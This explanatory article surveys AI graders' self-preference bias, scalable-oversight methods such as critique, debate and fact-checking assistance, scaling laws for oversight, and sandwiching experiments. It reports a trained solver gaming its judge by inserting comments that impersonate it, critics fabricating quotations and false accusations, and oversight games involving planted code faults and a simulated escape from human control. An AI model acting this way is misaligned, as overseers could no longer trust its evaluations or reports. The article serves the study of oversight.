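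All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a good model will resemble a good grader. But after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation was still statistically significant, at between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the grader. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

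Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They caution that their results about grading are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the favouritism would require making a model less similar to the grader without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

If the trend continues, a grader's mistakes will become harder to notice and more similar to those of the system it grades. The grader would then accept a larger share of the system's wrong outputs, because it would have made the same mistakes itself.

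### Self-preference

A model that grades its own work is the extreme case of a grader resembling the system it evaluates. It's hard to measure how much the model is biased towards its own answers, because sometimes they are better.

Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two with 20 models and 100 everyday requests, such as an easy way to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten. The researchers treated two answers to the same request as equally good if their average scores differed by 0.25 or less. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, with the pair shown in both orders, and the researchers measured how often it chose its own both times. They then subtracted how often the model chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

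Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference.

The study covered in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) found no significant correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. The article nevertheless reported that greater capability often came with more bias, and the study's introduction makes a similar claim. It is safer to conclude only that a more capable grader isn't necessarily a fair one.

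The study is itself circular because it used two AI graders, GPT-5 and Gemini, to determine which answers were equally good. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point cutoff for treating two answers as equal. Averaging the two scores reduces the noise, but some of the apparent bias may be a real difference in quality that the scores didn't capture.

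*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions along with their own. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The eight included newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and two Qwen models whose answers came last in the combined rankings.

The two studies measure different things, which may explain why they disagree. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is safe will recommend it, then mark the recommendation as correct. The medical study counts this as self-preference, though the model is only repeating the same error. Hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent this, and explicit knowledge of the author did not explain the bias in that study.

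Evaluators can prevent a model from favouring its own outputs by using a different model as the grader, but that grader can still favour outputs from related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings between different models built on Qwen.

### What better graders can repair

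AI graders don't have to be perfect to be worth using. Yang and colleagues spent $77.81 scoring 2,000 answers with AI and estimate that human labels would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Human graders are also inconsistent, as the Boston doctors were, and evaluators can improve AI graders in several ways.

The simplest way to improve an AI grader is to use a stronger model. GPT-5 mini recognised many correct mathematical answers that the older Omni-Judge had rejected, and a grader that makes fewer mistakes than the system it grades can cut the number of true labels needed by well over half. A laboratory can therefore grade last year's models quite well with this year's. But there is no stronger model to grade the strongest one, whose abilities are least known.

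Giving the grader tools may help more than giving it more knowledge. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys newer graders that run explicit checks instead of only reading the prompt. When a grader can run a program or look up a citation, grading may be much easier than the original task, an exception that Dorner and colleagues allow for. Tools won't help with a claim that no available tool can check.

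Rubrics make a grader answer several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Yang and colleagues had four of the most biased models compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took a majority of the five results. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, while asking the models to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased it slightly. Specialists can also write a rubric once and have a cheap grader apply it to thousands of answers. However, the specialists have to know in advance what a good answer contains. If a system proposes a sound treatment that none of them had considered, a grader that follows their rubric will mark it down.

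Giving the grader a reference answer addresses the weakness that Krumdick and colleagues found, because the grader no longer has to solve the problem. They report that expert-written references largely closed the gap on questions the graders could not answer. References don't remove every bias, since the study of image-and-text models found self-preference both with and without them. Errors in a reference can also carry over into the grading, as happened when GPT-5 mini relied on an incomplete answer key. The main obstacle for superhuman tasks is that someone must already know the answer to write the reference.

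Panels of different models don't need an answer key. If 15 graders were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 80% of the time, the same as a single grader.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models' errors on legal questions were far from independent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because nobody can identify the best model without an answer key, and voting may still be better than picking a model at random.

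The same experiment suggests a more promising use for panels. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so in most cases where the majority was wrong, a model in the minority had the correct answer. An evaluator could send the questions on which the models disagree to a person. That person would have to work out which model was right, possibly on a subject that the models understand better than anyone available, and counting the votes would not help much.

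## Helping a weaker judge with critique and debate

Scalable oversight methods try to help a person or a weaker AI model judge better when settling a disagreement between AI graders. An *assisted judge* still gives the verdict, but another AI system points out possible errors, argues the opposite case or breaks the work into parts that are easier to check.

Helping a judge, like helping any other grader, improves the measurement only if it raises *t* − *f*, the rate at which the judge accepts right outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Help that only makes the judge more suspicious or more trusting lowers or raises both rates together, so it need not increase the difference.

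### Critique

In the simplest arrangement, the judge sees the task, the system's answer and a critique by an AI model. The critic only has to point to a flaw that the judge can confirm, such as an input on which a program fails.

William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Larger models wrote better critiques, but they also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that progress in AI helps the judge. The critic models also sometimes invented flaws.

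How often a critic invents flaws depends partly on its reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution by voting eight times. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic was therefore rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, even when it was right. The researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

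Without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. A judge who believes such falsehoods rejects correct work, so *t* drops and the system looks worse than it is.

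Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for the true verdict, which requires ground truth during training. A critic that only had to classify solutions learned to do so accurately, but one that had to convince the judge of the true verdict improved slowly. A critic can identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge that it is wrong.

### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each earns its reward by convincing the judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for an answer unopposed. The comparison shows whether opposition helps the judge more than extra explanation does.

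Debate fails when a false argument is so intricate that the honest debater cannot explain its flaw in terms the judge understands, or when the debaters cooperate to deceive the judge.

In 2024 studies, how much debate helped a judge depended on whether the judge could see the same information as the debaters. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none in tests where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters in the hidden-passage tests may have helped mainly by quoting the passage. On many superhuman tasks, the judge can read everything and still not know whether the answer is right, so the tests without hidden information are a better guide to whether debate would help.

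### One debate from answer to verdict

Elasky and colleagues use a version of debate in which a *proposer* answers a question and defends the answer. A *critic* then decides whether it agrees and argues accordingly, and a judge rules on the answer.

In one task, the proposer had to write a program that takes two numbers, *n* and *s*, and builds a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. In a tree, every node except the root hangs from another node, and a node's subtree is the node itself plus everything below it.

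The total is smallest when every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has *n* nodes and the other *n* − 1 subtrees have one node each, for a total of 2*n* − 1. For three nodes, that is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if *s* was smaller than *n*, so it would try to build three-node trees with totals of 3 or 4, which don't exist.

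When the judge saw only the answer, it went through the sample inputs from the problem statement and one trivial case, ticked off a list of checks and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the true minimum was 2*n* − 1. The judge worked out the minimum for itself and made up a three-node test that neither debater had run. It traced the program through the test and found that the tree's total was 5, not the requested number, so it ruled the program incorrect. The verdict was right, since the program passed only four of its ten hidden tests.

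### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model acted as proposer and critic, and the weaker one acted as judge. Three pairs worked on 976 programming problems and two on 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The ground truth came from hidden tests and answer grids.

The table gives approximate values of *t* − *f* for each format, calculated from the study's error counts. A perfect judge would score 1, and a judge whose verdicts were unrelated to the truth would score 0.

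| Proposer and critic / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

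The critic made a large difference in the first three pairs and little or none in the other two. The study's own measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. It was 14 to 16 points higher in debate than in consultancy for the first three pairs and did not differ significantly for the other two.

In the first pair, the proposer was right on about 74% of the problems. The judge accepted about 86% of the answers when it saw only the answers, 86% after consultancy and 79% after a debate, so debate removed more than half of the overestimate. Nearly all of the improvement over consultancy came from rejecting wrong answers. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted, *f*, fell from about 0.61 to 0.33, while the share of right answers it accepted, *t*, stayed near 0.95. Opus 4.5, by contrast, accepted only about 65% of the right answers on its own, and debate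 raised this to about 99%.

The researchers think two conditions explain why some pairs succeeded and others didn't. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, but in the two unsuccessful pairs the critic was no better at checking than the judge.

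Those judges also checked less for themselves when a critic was present. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own verification 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% of the time with one. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge described a special case for 0 that the program did not contain, dismissed the objection and reported 99% confidence in its verdict. The successful judges did their own verification at least 78% of the time in every format. These rates rely on labels from a single AI reviewer, which no human checked. Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairs, so the results can't show which condition matters more.

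In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict after the first critique as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so rebuttals added almost nothing and a single critique may be enough for grading. A second independent consultant did not work as well as a critic, at least in the two code pairs where the researchers tried it.

The size of the benefit also depends on how good the judge is without help. A simpler prompt improved the Qwen3.5-35B judge's verdicts after consultancy and cut the advantage of debate from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the original prompt, replacing the judge with the larger Qwen model cut the advantage to 3.3 points. Evaluators should therefore improve the judge's prompt before they credit debate with the gain.

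A faulty answer key can make debate look harmful. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after debate, compared with 30% without it. Elasky and colleagues attribute this result to faulty tests and ambiguous task descriptions. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

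Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. In the main debate condition, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again.

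Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. With only about 100 people in each of the five conditions, the difference between 57.6% and 48.8% could be due to chance.

An accuracy of 57.6% is also poor for a choice between two statements. If the judges' errors were equally common in both directions, *t* − *f* would be 0.15, and a 30-point gap between two systems would appear as less than five points. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but the gap would still appear as only about nine points. Individual judges were right 74% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. But an evaluator who keeps only these high-confidence verdicts will mostly measure performance on outputs that people find easy to judge.

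Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Weak judges have more to gain from good arguments but may be less able to recognise them.

A less adversarial format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. This format beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did 2.8% and 3.7% worse than debate with stronger ones. The comparison used only one pair of consultants, so it is at most a reason to test the format further.

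### Decomposition and help with fact-checking

A judge who can't assess a long answer may still be able to assess its parts. In *decomposition*, a helper splits the work into smaller questions and is rewarded for answers the judge can check. In an ambitious version called iterated amplification, AI models help a person with the smaller questions, and developers train a new model to reproduce the combined answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods researchers have not yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

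Small errors add up under decomposition. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a perfect report with 20 independent claims has only a 67% chance of passing every check. Checking each part separately can also miss flaws in the whole. For example, every sentence in a summary may be true even though the summary omits the most important finding.

Jain and colleagues built a limited form of decomposition into a fact-checking assistant. It splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

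On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, while the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. Using human verdicts for these sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold and measured the gain on the same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

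They then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only one, showing search results with selected quotations, significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. With this help, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and did not detectably fall when that verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided).

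Showing the assistant's reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Raters trusted the assistant too much, despite warnings that it could be mistaken. Showing them two opposing cases prevented this overtrust but didn't help them. But the assistant had no training in arguing both sides, and the display was long, which may have led raters to ignore it.

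A majority vote of evidence-assisted ratings reached 91.3% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences. Some participants had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a later round with more experienced raters, the evidence no longer helped, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made the raters less accurate.

Handing cases to people works only if they do better than the AI where it is unsure, and on a superhuman task they may not. The confidence measure also fails when an assistant makes the same mistake in every run, because it then shows full confidence and the case would never reach a human.

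### Oversight across a widening gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, to estimate how oversight changes as the system becomes more capable than the overseer. Each player has a rating for the game, and the Elo formula gives the overseer's chance of winning. The researchers also model how a player's game rating depends on its general ability, measured by ratings on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. In their model, the game rating stays flat until general ability reaches a minimum, then rises linearly until it levels off.

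The slopes of the lines differed between games. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were barely better at defeating them. In a game about hidden faults in code, extra capability helped the system planting the fault more than the overseer looking for it.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate the chance of success for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would give only a 51% chance. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimates with the best number of steps were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a social deduction game, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for a simulated escape from human control.

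Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half of the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. Success generally fell as the capability gap widened, with debate levelling off near 50%. If we treat 51.7% as the accuracy of a single judge, a true 30-point gap between two systems would be measured as about one point.

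These are extrapolations from simplified games in which researchers told the models to behave adversarially, so they don't give the failure rate of any real grading method. They seem to conflict with the critique experiments, where a critic much better than the judge helped, but that critic was free to agree with a correct answer, while the systems in these games were trying to defeat the overseer. A widening gap between the stronger system and the judge may therefore help or hurt, depending on how the system uses its ability and whether the judge can still check what it says.

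### How a failing judge distorts a trend

Suppose an assisted judge grades three successive systems. It is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, but its accuracy falls as the systems improve.

| System | True share of correct outputs | Judge's accuracy | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 95% | 68% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Third | 90% | 72.5% | 68% |

The systems improve by 20 points, but the score stays flat. If the judge's accuracy on the third system's outputs fell to 60%, that system's score would drop to 58%, and the best system would have the lowest score.

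A judge's scores for a solver can also rise while its answers get worse. When Kenton and colleagues trained their solver without a critic, the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell, but the judge's scores kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, among other tricks. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

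With a critic limited to about 100 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Debate also raised that peak slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by training on the true answers.

The solver in this experiment learned from the same judge that scored it, so it had ample opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using a judge that developers did not use in training, although a related model may have the same weaknesses. They also need to remeasure the judge's accuracy for each new system and whenever they change the critic, the prompt or the raters. This requires outputs for which someone else can establish the correct verdict, so researchers test oversight methods on tasks that experts can still check.

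## Sandwiching: testing an oversight method where experts can still check it

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed such a test in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the AI model is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model, and the more capable group checks whether the work is reliable.

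One of Cotra's examples is medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any doctor could read, but also from discredited studies and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training try to get only sound advice from it, without consulting doctors or medical books. They might ask each question in several ways and accept only consistent answers. Doctors then check the results.

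The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system. They have a capable model they can't fully trust and no sure way to tell whether their own decisions are right, but here experts can check those decisions.

### The inner and outer loops

Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work without help from the experts. They try a way of overseeing the model, look at the results and adjust until they are convinced that the model performs well. In the outer loop, the experts review the result and compare it with what the model can do under their own careful supervision. The researchers then revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again.

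Sandwiching evaluates the model and the oversight method at the same time. Suppose the model gives 100 pieces of medical advice and the non-experts accept 85 of them, so they score the model at 85%. The doctors find that only 75 are sound, so the true score is 75%. The non-experts accepted 70 of the 75 sound pieces and 15 of the 25 unsound ones, which means they accept right outputs at a rate *t* of 0.93 and wrong ones at a rate *f* of 0.60. Their score was only ten percentage points too high, but because they miss 60% of the errors, it could be much less accurate for a worse model.

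The aim is a method that non-experts could use correctly on the first attempt, without expert feedback. Repeating the outer loop many times can mislead researchers into thinking they have found one. If they try 20 methods that all have a true accuracy of 75%, and test each on 100 questions, the best will typically score about 83%. They need to test that method on fresh questions to find out whether its score was due to luck.

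### An exam with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, in which the oversight method was just conversation. Non-experts chatted with a language-model assistant with 52 billion parameters and then answered multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, which requires specialist knowledge, and from QuALITY, the short-story questions with the five-minute limit.

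Five people worked on each task, but the results include only four of them. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The participants did not train the model. No experts took part; existing answer keys replaced their review, and the expert scores are estimates from earlier publications.

One participant had to classify a clause in a deed that restricted later buyers of some farmland to building single-family homes on plots of at least two acres. The participant asked the assistant what such a clause was called, cleared its memory, and asked it to define each of the four legal terms offered as answers. After clearing its memory again, the participant asked it the whole question and correctly chose "negative covenant". Others split a question into separate true-or-false questions to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On the stories, participants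 asked for quotations and searched the text to check that they were real.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted people, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Unassisted people, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Assisted people, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Assisted people, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

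Each vote is weighted by the voter's confidence. Comparing assisted with unassisted votes, the assistant closed (78.0 − 66.0)/(90.0 − 66.0), or 50%, of the gap between non-experts and experts on MMLU, and 83% on QuALITY. For individuals, it closed 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. Performance gap recovered, a measure for training methods, has a similar form. Comparing the assisted vote with unassisted individuals would give 63% on MMLU, but part of that gain comes from voting rather than from the assistant.

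These shares are rough. The 90% for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of experts would score, and if the true figure were 95%, the votes would have closed only 41% of the gap. With 100 questions in each condition, the 12-point gain in the MMLU vote also has a margin of error of about 12 points. The gain on QuALITY is much too large to be chance.

Unassisted people are also an easy baseline to beat, because a participant could match the model's score by copying its answers. The model's best setting is a better baseline for measuring whether people added anything to its performance. From that baseline, assisted individuals closed 40% of the gap to experts on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY, which is still a real improvement.

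The assisted votes on MMLU aren't accurate enough to grade strong systems. If an evaluator used them as an answer key, 22% of the key would be wrong and a perfect system would score 78%. Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on MMLU in 2024, was already about as accurate as this key.

### Confidence, outliers and revealed answers

The assistant made people more confident as well as more accurate. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions. About 16 of those 84 answers were wrong, but only about one should have been if the confidence were accurate. The vote got 22 questions wrong in all, so most of its errors came with maximum confidence. An evaluator who kept only the answers with 99% confidence would have raised accuracy only from 78% to 81%.

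The voting rule probably contributed to this. It multiplies the participants' probabilities, which makes sense if their errors are independent, but all four had consulted the same assistant.

Bowman and colleagues excluded two participants who had beaten the model without help, one scoring 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. They couldn't entirely rule out cheating, but thought that the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading. The exclusion is reasonable, but it makes cases in which the assistant doesn't help harder to observe. Both participants did better alone than the combined vote of the other four with the assistant.

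Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every question so that they could try different strategies and learn which ones worked. This is the most serious departure from the design, because nobody can provide such feedback on a superhuman task. Participants came to trust the assistant on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, and they could check that impression against the answers. Without the answers, they would have had to decide for themselves when their method was reliable enough, which is the decision the inner loop is supposed to test. The overconfidence and the exclusions make the size of the gain uncertain, but revealing the answers removed the hardest part of oversight from the experiment.

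Participants' accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so the feedback may not have taught them much. But this comparison would miss anything they learned in the first few questions. The QuALITY instructions also told them that the assistant gets less than three quarters of the answers right by itself, and measuring that accuracy required an answer key.

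### Knowledge that the model lacked

People can beat a model without being good at overseeing it if they know some things that it doesn't. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the 2022 conversations and suggests that this accounts for part of the gain on MMLU. Participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the assistant, we might expect more messages on the questions they got right. The pattern would make sense if people answered the questions they knew and otherwise went along with the assistant.

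A rough calculation gives the score this strategy could produce. Suppose the unassisted participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. To score 57.2%, they must have known about 43% of the answers. If they had kept those answers and copied the model on everything else, and the model was right on 57.2% of the remaining questions (its overall accuracy when asked directly), they would have scored about 76%. The assisted participants scored 75.4%.

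The match is partly luck, because people sometimes misjudge what they know and the model was probably less accurate on the questions that stumped them. The reanalysis has a weakness, since people are likely to ask more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Even so, the gain on MMLU can't be taken as evidence that people detected the model's errors by questioning it.

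On QuALITY, by contrast, the number of messages had no relationship with accuracy, and the same calculation predicts 72% instead of the 76.8% that people achieved. Participants could check a quotation against the story, so they had a way to catch the assistant's mistakes without relying on what they already knew.

As long as there is still something to check against, gains from checking could last longer than gains from human knowledge, which will shrink as models learn what people know.

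### Two experiments with harder questions

*Confirmation bias* also reports two new experiments, with questions chosen so that participants would know very little about the topics. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two options, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. They knew the assistant was usually but not always right, and they had advice based on strategies that had seemed to work in 2022. This time they didn't see the correct answers as they went along. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but this was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model.

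Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. This made no significant difference overall, though in an exploratory analysis these participants did better when the model was wrong. Offering some participants a bonus had no detectable effect either.

Each participant saw one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. In 72 of these 192 cases, the participant still reached the right answer. In 20 of the 72, the assistant had supported the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant may not have needed to detect anything. In 40, the participant got the assistant to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Catching contradictions is a form of oversight, but it would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or that lies competently.

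If we count agreeing with the model's original answer as accepting it, the participants' *t* was about 0.82 and their *f* about 0.63. They would have given the model a score of about 77%, close to the true 75%, because the right answers they rejected nearly offset the wrong ones they accepted. A sandwiching experiment that compared only these overall scores would make the method look excellent, even though, with the same error rates, a model that was right half of the time would score 72% and one that was right 95% of the time would score 81%.

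The second experiment gave people internet access and much more time. In the main comparison, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4, such as what exactly a particular Lojban word means.

The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group did better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers. One reason may be that the help was poor, since experts judged only about 40% of the suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

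Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. This was true even of those who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The likely explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. A wrong answer can still contain many true statements, and people who confirm a few of them may come to trust its conclusion.

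Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but it would be worth testing whether judges do better if they finish their own research before seeing the system's answer.

Both experiments tested very simple help on models that are now old, so they don't show that debate or better critiques would fail. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, for example, found a benefit from showing people evidence when it used human verdicts only where the AI was unsure. The two experiments do establish that, for a sandwiching experiment to succeed, assisted people must at least beat the model they are overseeing on questions they couldn't already answer themselves.

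### Models in every role

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Paying the 106 freelancers $17.50 per question cost about $89,000 before bonuses. In *artificial sandwiching*, a weak AI model replaces the non-experts and oversees a stronger but imperfect model, while an answer key or an even stronger model replaces the experts.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) counts the 2024 debate studies by Khan and Kenton as examples of sandwiching. More recent experiments by Elasky and colleagues, in which weaker models judged programs and visual puzzles, have the same structure. Researchers can repeat tests with model judges thousands of times and vary the gap in ability between the models, which they can hardly do with people.

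In artificial sandwiching, the weak model may not behave like the person without expert knowledge whom it replaces. Carro and colleagues found that debate made human judges more accurate but sharply reduced the accuracy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B. The small model may also share misconceptions with the large one, since models tend to make similar mistakes. Artificial sandwiching is therefore better for discarding bad ideas and refining promising ones than for predicting how well people would do.

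The strong model must also be untrustworthy in some way. If it always tries to help, a weak model overseeing it can do well by copying its answers, and the experiment mostly measures how good the strong model is. Debate gives the strong model a reason to mislead, because a model that has to defend a wrong answer will look for the most convincing evidence for it. Bowman and colleagues consider debate a good fit for sandwiching because it makes even a normally helpful model a realistic challenge for the overseer. For other methods, researchers have to introduce the fault themselves, for example by having a chess engine occasionally recommend a bad move.

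### Checking whether the overseer found the real error

An overseer can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. A reader might reject a faulty proof because they dislike its style, and an experiment that records only the verdict would count them as correct. That reader would miss the same error in a well-written proof.

FindTheFlaws is a group of five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts confirmed that some of the solutions were correct and marked or described the errors in the others. Researchers can therefore test both whether an overseer notices that a solution is flawed and whether it identifies the actual mistake. On a set of hard science questions, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at saying what the flaw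 was.

The table shows how often the best model and human experts identified the error when there was one.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to difficult medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |
| Legal reasoning | 82% | 59% |
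| Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Surgical reasoning | 82% | 85% |

The human figures are less reliable than they look. The 34% comes from a single clinician, scored against annotations that drew on several clinicians, and the 85% comes from a majority vote of three clinicians on only 39 flawed sentences. Programmers often disagreed about what was wrong with the arguments in the third row. A version of Claude judged whether each description of an error matched the expert's, so the dataset's scores depend partly on AI judgement.

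Models or experts planted many of the errors, and these may differ in kind from the errors of a system that makes honest mistakes or tries to deceive its overseer. But whoever plants an error knows where it is, even if it would be very hard for another expert to find. Researchers can therefore measure *f* on somewhat harder material than experts could grade from scratch, as long as the solution was known to be correct before it was altered.

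### Where experts are still ahead

Sandwiching requires experts who are better than the model at the task. Once the model surpasses them, evaluators can no longer tell from a disagreement which side is wrong, and grading against the experts' answers will penalize an oversight method that correctly sides with the model. Sandwiching therefore cannot directly test oversight on superhuman tasks, and applying its results to those tasks requires extrapolation.

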